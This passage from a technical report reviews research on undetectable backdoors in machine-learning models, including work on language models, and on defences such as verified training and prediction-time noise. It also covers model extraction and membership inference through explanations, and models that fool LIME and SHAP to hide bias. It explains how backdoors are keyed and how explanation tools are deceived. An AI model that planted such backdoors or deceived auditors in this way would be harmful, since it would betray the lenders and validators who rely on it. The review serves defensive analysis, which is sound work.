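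The supplier can use the correct data and the correct training algorithm, and tamper only with the random numbers. They choose a secret key k, then draw each g so that it looks like ordinary random noise but makes g·k almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to an application gives

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(g·k)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b)),

because 2π times a half-integer is an odd multiple of π. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the total does too, and the decision flips. This works for almost any output weights that training produces, as long as the original decision wasn't extremely close.

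To distinguish these weights from honestly generated random ones, a validator would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that not even a quantum computer can solve these problems efficiently. A similar proof covers networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few variables and along which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

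This backdoor is easy to copy because the supplier adds the same k to every application. Anyone who obtains one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find k, then add it to any other application. The bank could also find k this way and confirm the backdoor by checking whether adding it flips other decisions.

### Why certificates of robustness fail too

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a model's decision on a given input. It would seem to rule out backdoors that a small change to the input can trigger.

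Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust model h. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in models of this type, there is also a model h̃ that looks the same as h, but for every input, h̃ gives the opposite decision on some nearby input. An efficient procedure that certified h and refused to certify h̃ would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient procedure that never issues a false certificate must also refuse to certify almost all of the robust models.

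This argument applies to white-box certificates only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. It holds for random Fourier features even if the supplier trains the output weights with a method designed for robustness. The same problem applies to procedures that only query a model, for models of any type. The argument doesn't rule out certificates for models small enough to check exhaustively.

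### From theorem to working code

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a much wider class of networks. It uses a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. The technique is far too slow for practical use. The honest models also have to contain scrambled code, which a bank would have good reason to refuse.

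The backdoor for random Fourier features was much easier to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it in ordinary Python with two standard numerical libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs, and the key changed ten of them. The model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key initially flipped 86.9% of decisions, and more than 99.7% after they brought the weighted sums closer to half-integers. None of six statistical checks on the weights and outputs distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

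These checks don't show that the backdoor would be undetectable at this size. The proof concerns what happens as models grow, and Collins and colleagues used at most 128 inputs, chosen for convenience. They did not test a validator who adapts each query to earlier answers or check whether the backdoor survives retraining or added noise.

Their control test also casts doubt on how useful the key is. A random fake key flipped about 49% of decisions, so an attacker without the real key would succeed about 97% of the time within five random attempts, if the attempts were independent. This is probably because the key is large. It moves each of the ten inputs by about two units, which would be a very large change to someone's income if a unit is one standard deviation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a related criticism of the 2022 construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep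 Neural Networks*. They say that attackers without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that are more effective than those the key provides.

### A backdoor that makes different inputs look alike

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different kind of result for deep networks. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power would be of little help in finding them. The proof has three conditions:

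- The first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress n inputs into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker picks a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s, one for each input value, and draws random first-layer weights that almost cancel it out. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, so two distant inputs produce almost the same model output. Backdoors usually make similar inputs produce different outputs instead. A fraudster who knows z could start from a payment that the model clears and change every field without changing the score much, but could not directly use z to turn a refusal into an approval.

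Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs that match nearly as closely as those found with it. In small experiments, the best of three other search methods found pairs whose difference after the first layer was roughly 200 to 400 million times larger than that of pairs found with the key. These experiments used stronger backdoors than the theorem covers, so they are not evidence of statistical undetectability.

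The best possible test can tell the two kinds of model apart with an advantage of about √(m/n), where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. This is small only if the first layer reduces its n inputs to a much smaller number, m. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 inputs into 256 numbers, which gives √(256/784) ≈ 0.57. That is too large to reassure an attacker, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for later work. Credit models have far fewer inputs. A network that reduced 46 inputs to five would give about 0.33.

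### Backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers of the kind people download and use. They added a faint signal, along a secret direction, to some of the weights in the final layers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, their attack succeeded 93.5–99.6% of the time. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. One of them, Neural Cleanse, had a fairer test here than on credit data because every dataset had at least ten classes.

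The proof shows that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this comparison is artificial because ordinary training doesn't produce models with this added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because, under their assumptions, adding the noise to a clean model leaves its decisions exactly the same, so any sound detector would have to accept the noisy version.

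That is a reasonable answer if the validator judges a model only by its decisions. But a bank that could obtain the original weights could reject any copy that differed from them. The accuracy figures also weaken the claim of undetectability, since the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals on CIFAR-10. If the noisy model makes the same decisions as the original, a validator who knew the original's accuracy could use the drop to tell the backdoored model from the noisy one.

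Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by using directions that a network has already learned for separating one class from another. They strengthen one of these directions and find a change to the input image that pushes it along that direction. The attack worked on two common types of image network, and none of the five defences they tried removed it without ruining the model. However, they conjecture that the attack is undetectable and do not prove it.

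### What this means for a lender

The theorems show what a dishonest supplier could do, and the experiments used images or small test models. Neither is evidence that any deployed financial model contains an undetectable backdoor.

The white-box proofs also don't cover boosted trees, the most common choice for credit. The proofs depend on hiding a pattern among large numbers of random weights, which a boosted tree model doesn't have, since its questions and end points come from the training data. A supplier could still add a signature check to a tree model, because the black-box theorem covers every kind of model, but a client who could read the file would have a chance of finding it. White-box access is therefore more valuable for trees than the theorems might suggest. Clients who only send records to a vendor's server and receive scores don't have this protection for any type of model.

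Tabular data make some of these attacks harder. The key for random Fourier features changes a randomly chosen set of inputs, which could include the credit bureau's record of missed payments. The theorem doesn't require the altered record to obey the rules of real financial data, so it doesn't guarantee a feasible adversarial example. But attackers don't need a proof, since the measured backdoors in boosted trees described earlier worked very well without one.

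The theorems concern only the model, but a bank also has other evidence. Collins and colleagues point out that using the same key repeatedly could leave a pattern in the bank's logs of submitted inputs. And if a supplier sold approvals to people who couldn't repay, the loans would eventually default, although the bank might not realise they were connected.

### Verified training

Verified training is one way to prevent a supplier from planting an undetectable backdoor. The supplier gives the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply these numbers, the supplier could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server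 is honest.

Producing such a proof takes much more computing than training the model. The bank must also know the correct procedure. A bank that hires a supplier for its expertise, and lets it choose the data and design the model, has no agreed procedure to verify. And if the agreed data contain poisoned records, the proof will correctly confirm that the supplier trained the model as agreed, even though the model is poisoned.

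*ZKBoost* (2026) brings this approach to XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. The supplier commits to a dataset, so that it can't switch datasets later, and then proves, without revealing the data or the model, that it trained the model correctly. The adapted version's accuracy is within 1% of standard XGBoost's. The paper also reports that earlier systems for proving correct training or predictions had gaps that let a dishonest provider cheat, so a bank would want independent experts to examine any such system before relying on it.

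A simpler option for a lender that owns its data is to rerun the supplier's training procedure with its own random numbers and use the resulting model instead. Training 500 small trees on 200,000 loans takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The cryptographic proof is useful mainly when the supplier won't share the data or the model.

### Noise at prediction time

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that works on a finished model without finding the backdoor. For each application, the bank adds random noise to the inputs many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and averages the outputs. If the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each input, the averaged model h* satisfies

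|h*(x) − h*(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − x′‖,

where e ≈ 2.718 and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Two similar applications must therefore get similar outputs, however malicious the original model is. This doesn't contradict the argument about certificates, because the guarantee applies to the averaged model and not to the one the supplier delivered.

This helps with the loan model that rewards amounts ending in 37. An applicant with z = −1 who asks for 12,037 scores 760, above the limit of 680. If the bank varies the amount randomly by a few hundred pounds and rounds to whole pounds, only about one noisy copy in a hundred ends in 37. The average bonus falls from 200 points to about 2, so the average score is 562 and the lender declines the application.

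A wider trigger is much harder to remove. If it moves one field by a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula requires noise with σ of about 1.5 standard deviations to guarantee that the output changes by at most 0.25. That much noise exceeds the natural variation between applicants and would obscure most of the information in the application. Less noise might work in practice, but without the guarantee. A supplier who knows how much noise the bank uses can also design the trigger to survive it.

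Noise can make honest decisions worse too. The proof that accuracy holds up applies only when the correct answer changes gradually as the inputs change, and the possible loss grows with σ and with the number of inputs. Many financial fields don't suit this kind of noise. A loan purpose can't change slightly, and adding noise to the loan amount alone produces records in which the instalment no longer matches. The averaging also takes time. Under the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, about 1,060 model runs are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of its true value with 99% probability, but bringing it within 0.01 takes about 106,000. The delay might be acceptable for a loan, but probably not for a card payment that needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

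A later paper by two of the same researchers and others, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), offers stronger guarantees when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. As a simple illustration, suppose the correct output f were a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To score an application x, the bank could choose r at random, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. The model would never receive the application itself, so a trigger in the application would have almost no chance of working. The methods need only black-box access, so a bank could use them on a vendor's secret model. But the proofs require the true labels to be close to a function of a particular mathematical form, and it is unclear whether the labels for loan defaults or card fraud are close enough.

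## How defenders and attackers use explanations

Honest explanations can help a bank discover tampering, but they also tell outsiders how its model decides.

### Starting from suspicious loans

A random sample of explanations will rarely include a triggered record, so a lender does better to choose records that are likely to contain one. Loans on which the borrower never made a single payment are a good place to start. Take the lender whose score adds 200 points when the amount ends in 37, and suppose that 30 of 100 such loans used the trigger. The other 70 borrowers had to earn their approval, so their incomes are at least two standard deviations above average, and income's average attribution among them is about 94.9. The average absolute attributions for the whole group are

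income: 0.7 × 94.9 + 0.3 × 31.9 ≈ 76

loan amount: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 199.8 ≈ 60.

Income looked 80 times as important as the loan amount among all applicants, but only 1.3 times as important among these 100 loans, which should surprise the validator. Sorting the loans by the loan amount's attribution would put the 30 triggered ones at the top, and their amounts all end in 37.

This works only after a backdoor has caused the lender to lose money. A trigger that makes a fraud model block a rival's customers leaves no unpaid loans to investigate. The explanations lenders already send to customers are little help either, because they cover refusals, and the applications containing the trigger were approved.

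A validator can also test the explanation tool itself. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants triggers in image classifiers, so that testers know which part of a picture an attribution should highlight. A bank that plants a harmless trigger to test its other checks, as suggested earlier, can use the same trigger to test its explanation tool. If the tool doesn't point to the planted trigger, the bank has little reason to trust it to find an unknown one.

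### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Defenders can also explain the same records before and after retraining and look for features whose attributions have changed. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) tests this on simulated agents that move around a grid. It concludes that about 100 test cases are enough to detect poisoning if the tester has a clean model for comparison. But the clearest changes came at high levels of poisoning. At 40% poisoning, the model's performance had fallen to 63%, and a bank would notice damage on that scale without SHAP.

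Poisoning aimed at one group is harder to see. In the earlier example, a broker's false reports lowered the apparent default rate of self-employed drivers from 15% to 5%. If the model learns this through an occupation field, the field's attribution for a driver, measured on the scale of F, falls by

ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 1.2.

That is a large change, but drivers are only 1% of borrowers, so the average over all records changes by only about 0.012. More than a third of random samples of 100 records would contain no drivers. The validator therefore has to compare attributions separately for every group that an outside party could have influenced.

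Attributions also change without an attack, because the economy changes and training is partly random. A lender can estimate the variation due to randomness by retraining several times on the same trusted data with different random seeds, and then investigate only larger changes. Retraining can't distinguish poisoning from a real change in borrowers' behaviour, so someone has to check the new labels.

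### Detectors trained on attributions

A third procedure automates the search. Developers attack their own model, compute SHAP values for the original and altered records, and train a second model to tell the two sets apart. The idea comes from image recognition. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) trains a neural network on SHAP values for an image classifier's internal features, using 1,280 values for each picture of a handwritten digit. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) uses 10,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and finds that even simple classifiers detect the altered ones with high accuracy.

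The results for tabular data are much less encouraging. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) measures the share of altered records that have an unusual SHAP value for at least one feature. On data from intensive care patients, that share was typically below 7% for models built from decision trees.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an altered photograph contains a pattern no camera would produce, while an altered loan application may be identical to an honest one. An applicant who rounds 23 months in a job up to 24 gets the same explanation as someone who has worked there for 24 months and matches them in every other field. A detector that uses only the record and its attributions cannot distinguish the two applicants.

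False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applications are altered, and a detector catches 95 of them while flagging 1% of honest ones. It also raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A bank would need to know the false-alarm rate before assigning investigators to check the alarms, but published rates for attribution-based detectors on financial records are hard to find.

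### A switch between two credit models

In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that makes false alarms less harmful. They studied neural networks that predict defaults in peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to one another through an online platform. Adversarial training protected the model against altered inputs but made it somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones. They therefore combined two models and used SHAP values to switch between them. The adversarially trained model handles records that look altered, and the other model handles the rest.

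On unaltered data, this arrangement had a ROC AUC 0.0541 higher than adversarial training alone, a substantial gain for a credit model, and it was equally robust under attack. The equal robustness suggests that the switch redirected nearly all the altered records that mattered. An honest applicant redirected by mistake still gets a decision from a reasonably good model, so nobody has to investigate an alarm.

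The benefit depends on how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. In the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues described earlier, training on a mixture of attacks only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered loans, so a switch could recover little.

An attacker who knows about the switch could also look for a record that the ordinary model approves and the switch classifies as normal. The two main comparisons don't show how well the defence would perform against such an attacker, and the intensive care results suggest that such records may be common in tabular data. A lender should test the switch against an attacker who can query both the credit model and the detector. It should also measure how many honest applicants the switch redirects, because a less accurate model then scores them.

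### Choosing which field to change

*MISLEAD* (2024) uses SHAP rankings in an evasion attack on tabular data to focus the search on the fields that matter most. Attackers who poison data can also use rankings. Pleiter and colleagues prioritized important features when choosing which fields would carry their triggers, and got the rankings from substitute models trained on clean data.

Few applicants will run SHAP themselves, but many receive reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "time in current employment too short". The applicant with an 8.4% estimated risk needed to change two of the five fields that applicants fill in, the stated loan purpose and the months in the job. There are ten possible pairs to try, but a refusal letter that named these two fields would leave only one.

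Reason codes often help an attacker less than this, because they name the fields that counted most against the applicant. These may be missed payments or existing debt, which come from the credit bureau and which the applicant can't edit. A counterfactual explanation is more useful to an attacker because it gives a change that would get the application approved. If it happened to reveal the backdoor, both the lender and its customers would learn about the flaw from the lender's letters.

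An honest customer and a fraudster may respond to an explanation in the same way on paper. Both report a longer time in their job, but only the honest customer has worked there that long.

### Copying a credit model

An outsider can also use explanations to build a copy of a model, which researchers call model extraction. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of n test cases on which the copy S and the original f give the same decision:

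fidelity = (1/n) × (number of cases x where S(x) = f(x)).

Counterfactual explanations make a model easier to copy because each query produces two labelled examples, the submitted case and a nearby case with the opposite decision. The model's decision boundary must lie between them.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, measured how well an attacker could copy a model from such explanations, using the records of about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. The target was a neural network that predicted defaults with 80.7% accuracy. The attacker submitted realistic customer records and received one counterfactual for each.

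| What the attacker obtained | Fidelity | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,948 decisions, no explanations | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| 100 decisions with counterfactuals | 97.1% | 80.2% |
| 250 decisions with counterfactuals | 97.9% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 decisions with counterfactuals | 98.6% | 80.5% |

Attackers who didn't know the network's design did about as well after trying five designs and keeping the best.

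The comparison with plain decisions probably makes the counterfactual attack look better than it is. About 78% of the customers in this dataset didn't default, so a copy that predicted "no default" for everyone would also be about 78% accurate. The same coincidence appears in the study's census data, where the copy made without explanations was 76.1% accurate and about 76% of people had the more common answer. These copies may have learned only which answer was more common, and a competent attacker would surely do better with nearly 5,000 decisions. The counterfactual attack is still impressive, since 100 queries removed about three quarters of the disagreements that a copy always predicting "no default" would leave.

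The attacker's knowledge of the customers also matters greatly. On the census data, 1,000 queries gave fidelity of 94–95% with realistic records, and about 93% when the attacker knew only how common each value was in each field. Fidelity fell to 84–86% with records generated uniformly at random, not far above the roughly 81% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. Keeping the customer file secret would therefore protect a lender less than it might expect, because published statistics on incomes and loan sizes could supply much of what an attacker needs.

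Simple models are easier to copy exactly. Suppose a lender approves an application when w·x + b ≥ 0, where w holds the weights of the fields. If "closest" means ordinary straight-line distance, the closest approved version of a refused application x is

x′ = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] × w.

The difference between x′ and x is a multiple of w, so a single exact counterfactual reveals the relative weight of every field. The value of b follows because x′ lies on the boundary. Each answer reveals less if the distance favours changing only a few fields, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, but with eight numerical fields, eight suitably varied points on the boundary would still determine it. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that a small number of targeted queries can recover the exact parameters of linear models, and that the number depends on the distance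 measure and on how far beyond the boundary the counterfactuals lie. It also describes earlier work that rebuilt decision trees exactly, but notes that many types of model still have no such bounds on the number of queries.

Exact SHAP values can reveal just as much about a weighted sum. In the income example, two applicants whose incomes differ by one unit could compare their attributions and learn that each unit is worth 40 points.

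A fraudster can query a copy any number of times without the lender noticing, which allows searches as long as the one against the Luxembourg overdraft model. Aïvodji and colleagues didn't test whether altered applications that worked on their copies would also succeed against the original. They also assumed that the service explained every decision. A lender has no reason to tell approved customers what would have got them refused, and if it explained only refusals, it would reveal fewer pairs.

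### Leaks about training records

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the training data came from one lender's loan book, a positive answer reveals that the person borrowed there. The attack is possible because models often fit the records they were trained on more closely than other records.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) used counterfactual explanations, the advice lenders give refused applicants on what to change, to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Training records tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than other records, and the size of the change in a counterfactual estimates that distance. LIME seemed safer because, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, such tools query the model on unrealistic inputs,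 and the answers give an attacker little useful information.

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, got around this by using the record's distance from the boundary of LIME's simple model, which can be calculated from that model's published coefficients. With LIME, they correctly classified 85% of records as members or non-members on shopping data, 71% on location data and 64% on hospital data. The table shows their results with three methods for generating counterfactuals, where guessing would score 50%.

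| Data | Fields | NICE | Wachter's method | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Hospital stays | 6,170 | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Locations | 446 | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Census income | 14 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

After calibration on a few dozen records whose membership the attacker already knew, the attack needed only one query per person. An earlier attack that located the boundary from decisions alone needed about 2,500 queries per person to match the strongest competing attack. A failure to produce an explanation can also help reveal membership. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members.

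The last row is the most relevant to a small credit model. The census data have few fields, and the model fitted new records about as well as its training records, so attackers had nothing to exploit. The hypothetical loan model, with eight fields and 200,000 past loans, would probably leak little too. A fraud model with hundreds of fields could leak more.

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use SHAP values to identify the training records of a boosted-tree model built on IEEE-CIS payments. The attacker identified them with 61.67% accuracy, clearly better than guessing. But the researchers had deliberately tuned the model to overfit and had trained the attacker on 2,800 explanations correctly labeled by whether the record was in the training data, and a real outsider would rarely have either advantage.

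They also tested a defence that adds random noise to the SHAP values, and attack accuracy fell to 49.75%. This is weaker evidence for the noise than it seems. They applied the noise to a different system, which combined models trained separately by three simulated banks, and the attack was only 51.58% accurate there before they added any. With 1,200 test cases, chance alone produces a typical error of

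√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

so there was hardly any leak left for the noise to remove. The experiment is more convincing about where not to put noise. Adding it to the trees' own outputs reduced the model to guessing.

*DeepLeak* (2026) audits 15 explanation methods and reports that limiting extreme attributions, adding noise and hiding some values reduced leakage by up to 95%, with negligible loss of usefulness. Developers can also act earlier, during training. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) train on a smaller set of informative records and add noise so that the model memorises less. They tested this on brainwave and Wi-Fi data and present it as a compromise between privacy, accuracy and explanation quality.

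### Customers, validators and the public

Customers have a strong claim to reasons, because a refused applicant may be the only person who can notice that the lender's file on them includes someone else's debt. Hamdache and colleagues note that US law requires reasons for adverse credit decisions and that EU law requires explanations for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues surveyed more than 70 publications on attacks involving explanation tools, and they say such rules are one reason firms are adopting these tools.

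The measured attacks don't justify refusing to give customers reasons. The most successful ones used exact counterfactuals from an automated service, whereas a refused borrower normally needs only one short explanation. The risk grows when a lender offers instant quotes with explanations online or a broker can collect thousands of them.

Validators need much more detail than customers do, including exact attributions for individual records, and they need to be able to submit invented records. This access would be dangerous if a fraudster had it, but a bank can identify its validators, log their queries and bind them to confidentiality. Giving validators only the explanations that customers receive would do little to stop outsiders and would make hidden flaws harder to find.

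Publishing a general ranking of features carries a different risk, because anyone can read it, including people who have never applied for credit, and the lender can't take it back. The M-score is the extreme case, since its whole formula is public. A ranking alone reveals almost nothing about any one training record, and it isn't enough to make a precise copy of a complex model.

### Query limits and coarser reasons

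Query limits work well against attacks that need thousands of answers, but less well against copying a model from 250 explanations or running a membership test that needs only one. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their queries could all be sent at once, without being adjusted to earlier answers, so they would look much like ordinary traffic. An attacker could also spread them over several accounts.

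Identity checks make application limits more effective. If a lender allows each verified person three applications a year, a fraudster would need 84 people to collect 250 explanations in a year. That would deter most fraudsters, but one busy broker could collect that many without breaking any rule, so brokers need their own limits.

Lenders can also give coarser reasons. A letter that lists the four main reasons in order, out of eight possible fields, has 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible forms, while eight attributions with three digits each have about 10²⁴ possible combinations. The customer still learns what to check or improve, but someone trying to copy the model would need far more letters. For counterfactuals, the lender could round the suggested income up to the next £5,000, though the customer may then wait for a higher income than the model requires.

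Noise is harder to justify in a letter to a customer. In Gul and Homayounvala's experiment, two of the ten most important features dropped out of the top ten. Two identical applicants could receive different reasons, and a lender that has to state its actual reasons might state the wrong ones.

A lender can also make the reasons less useful to liars by checking what applicants say. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018), which has co-authors at the insurer AXA, proposes showing a human expert the fields on which a particular decision depends, so that the expert can verify them. If an approval depends on one extra month in the job, the lender asks for a payslip. This takes more staff time than keeping the reasons secret, but it also catches applicants who guessed which field to change.

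## Explanations manipulated to hide a flaw

The explanations discussed so far were sometimes incomplete or unstable, but they were not intended to deceive. Someone who wants to hide a flaw can deliberately make explanations false or misleading. The best-studied motive is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair. Another motive is hiding a backdoor.

### Who manipulates explanations, and where

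Goethals and colleagues point out that whoever supplies a model's explanations can mislead people even without authority over the model or its data. They describe a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group and tells a refused applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan. That may be true, but the explanation leaves out that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it.

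A lender can discriminate through its explanations even if its model treats two groups identically. It could tell favoured applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell everyone else to earn far more. Its explanations could also steer customers towards the interest rate that earns the lender the most.

A manipulator can alter the model, alter the data that the explanation tool uses, or choose a tool or setting that hides the flaw. The manipulation doesn't need to be very sophisticated to fool people. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 crowd workers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. In another study, people trusted a model less when its explanation included race or gender. A dishonest lender may therefore only need to keep such features from ranking near the top of an explanation.

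### Different answers for artificial records

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by asking it about artificial records, many of which could never occur. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed that a model can exploit this by answering such records differently from real ones:

e(x) = f(x), if x looks like a real record

e(x) = ψ(x), if x looks like a record made by an explanation tool.

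Here f is the biased model that the lender wants to use and ψ is a harmless one. Customers submit real records, so f decides their applications. The explanation tool mostly receives answers from ψ, and it describes those answers accurately.

One test used the German Credit dataset of loan applicants. The biased model decided by gender alone, and the harmless one by loan payments relative to income. Against LIME, the combined model made the same decision as the biased one on every real record. The manipulation worked less well against SHAP. It moved the importance away from gender for 85% of applicants, but the combined model matched the biased one on only 80% of real records, so a lender hiding its bias this way would have lost a fifth of the decisions it wanted.

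SHAP's artificial records are harder to recognise than LIME's because they combine values from real records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) measured how well the manipulated model distinguished real records from artificial ones on the German Credit dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 99% against LIME and 71% against SHAP, compared with 50% for guessing.

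### Later results on German Credit

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack and compared LIME and SHAP with its own method, described below. The table shows how often each tool ranked a feature first.

| Tool | Gender (the true reason) | Loan payments relative to income | Another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| SHAP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rule of Thumb | 100% | 0% | 0% |

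SHAP still ranked gender second in 40% of the explanations and third in another 5%, so an auditor who investigated any appearance of gender in the top three would have had many reasons to look further. LIME ranked gender second or third in only 2% of cases.

The replications are not very independent. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) adapted the original code and used the attack on German Credit to test other measures of feature importance. The other studies also followed the original design, in which the biased model is a simple rule based on one sensitive feature. The replications confirm that the attack works, but they provide little evidence about a credit model in which gender is a minor influence among fifty others.

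### Comparing answers with those of similar records

Carmichael and Scheirer's defence checks whether a model's answers to artificial records fit its answers to similar real ones. They call this conditional anomaly detection because it looks for answers that are unusual given the record. For example, an approval is unusual if the most similar applicants were all refused, even though approvals are not unusual in themselves.

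The auditor first collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For each record under test, the method finds the most similar real records and computes

s = D_other / (D_other + D_same),

where D_same is the typical distance to neighbours that received the same decision and D_other is the typical distance to those that received the opposite one. Suppose the model approves an applicant whose approved neighbours are about 2 units away and whose refused neighbours are about 6 units away. The score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the distances were the other way round, it would be 0.25, and the approval would look odd.

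The detection score is in effect the average s of real records minus the average s of artificial ones. It rises when a model switches rules, because the harmless rule's answers conflict with the biased rule's on nearby records. The table gives the results for German Credit and two American datasets, COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Communities and Crime (local crime rates). Ranges in the table cover two versions of the attack.

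| Dataset | LIME, no concealment | LIME, concealment | SHAP, no concealment | SHAP, concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every concealed model without a false alarm, but with LIME the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. The LIME range is too narrow to rely on, because a bank checking a vendor's model doesn't know whether the model hides a flaw and would have to set the threshold using other data. A bank that uses this test should therefore probably use it with SHAP.

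The method can also repair an explanation by discarding artificial records with suspicious answers and generating new ones. On German Credit, hiding the flaw halved a measure of how faithfully SHAP ranked the features, from 0.24 to 0.12, and the repair raised it to 0.27. The method's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. On COMPAS, detection scores stabilized only with more than 1,000 artificial records per explained case, so checking 100 applicants could take over 100,000 queries.

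Carmichael and Scheirer tested their defence only on models that switch rules when given artificial records. The defence would probably miss the backdoor that rewards loan amounts ending in 37, because artificial records rarely contain the trigger, and those without it get the same answers as similar real records. Baniecki and Biecek also describe attacks that retrain a model to produce misleading explanations. The defence would miss these too if the retrained model treats real and artificial records alike.

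Another approach is to make the artificial records more realistic. Baniecki and Biecek list several versions of LIME and SHAP that do this, including one that lets the user specify which records are allowed. A lender already has many of the necessary rules, such as the formula that links a loan to its instalment. Carmichael and Scheirer note that the user-specified version needs experts to write the rules and works only with discrete data, so the lender would first have to sort incomes and loan amounts into bands.

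### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

An attack designed for one explanation tool may not fool another. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) try to use this by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They tested the combination on COMPAS, varying how well the manipulated model recognised artificial records, as measured by the F1 score (1 is perfect recognition).

LIME held up until F1 reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP got worse gradually from about 0.5. The combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, then declined more gently than LIME's. This is an improvement against a mediocre attacker, but Carmichael and Scheirer's manipulated models recognised LIME's records with 99% balanced accuracy on all three datasets. Although balanced accuracy is a different measure from F1, this result suggests that a competent attacker would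 be well beyond the range where the combination is reliable.

Multiplication is also an awkward way to combine the two. Two negative values give a positive product, so the result no longer shows whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. If one tool gives gender 0.40 and the other, having been fooled, gives it 0.01, the product is only 0.004. Gender then ranks high only if the harmless feature's product is even smaller. Chauhan and colleagues say that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values have no such limits in general, and in the earlier income example they ranged from −40 to 199.8.

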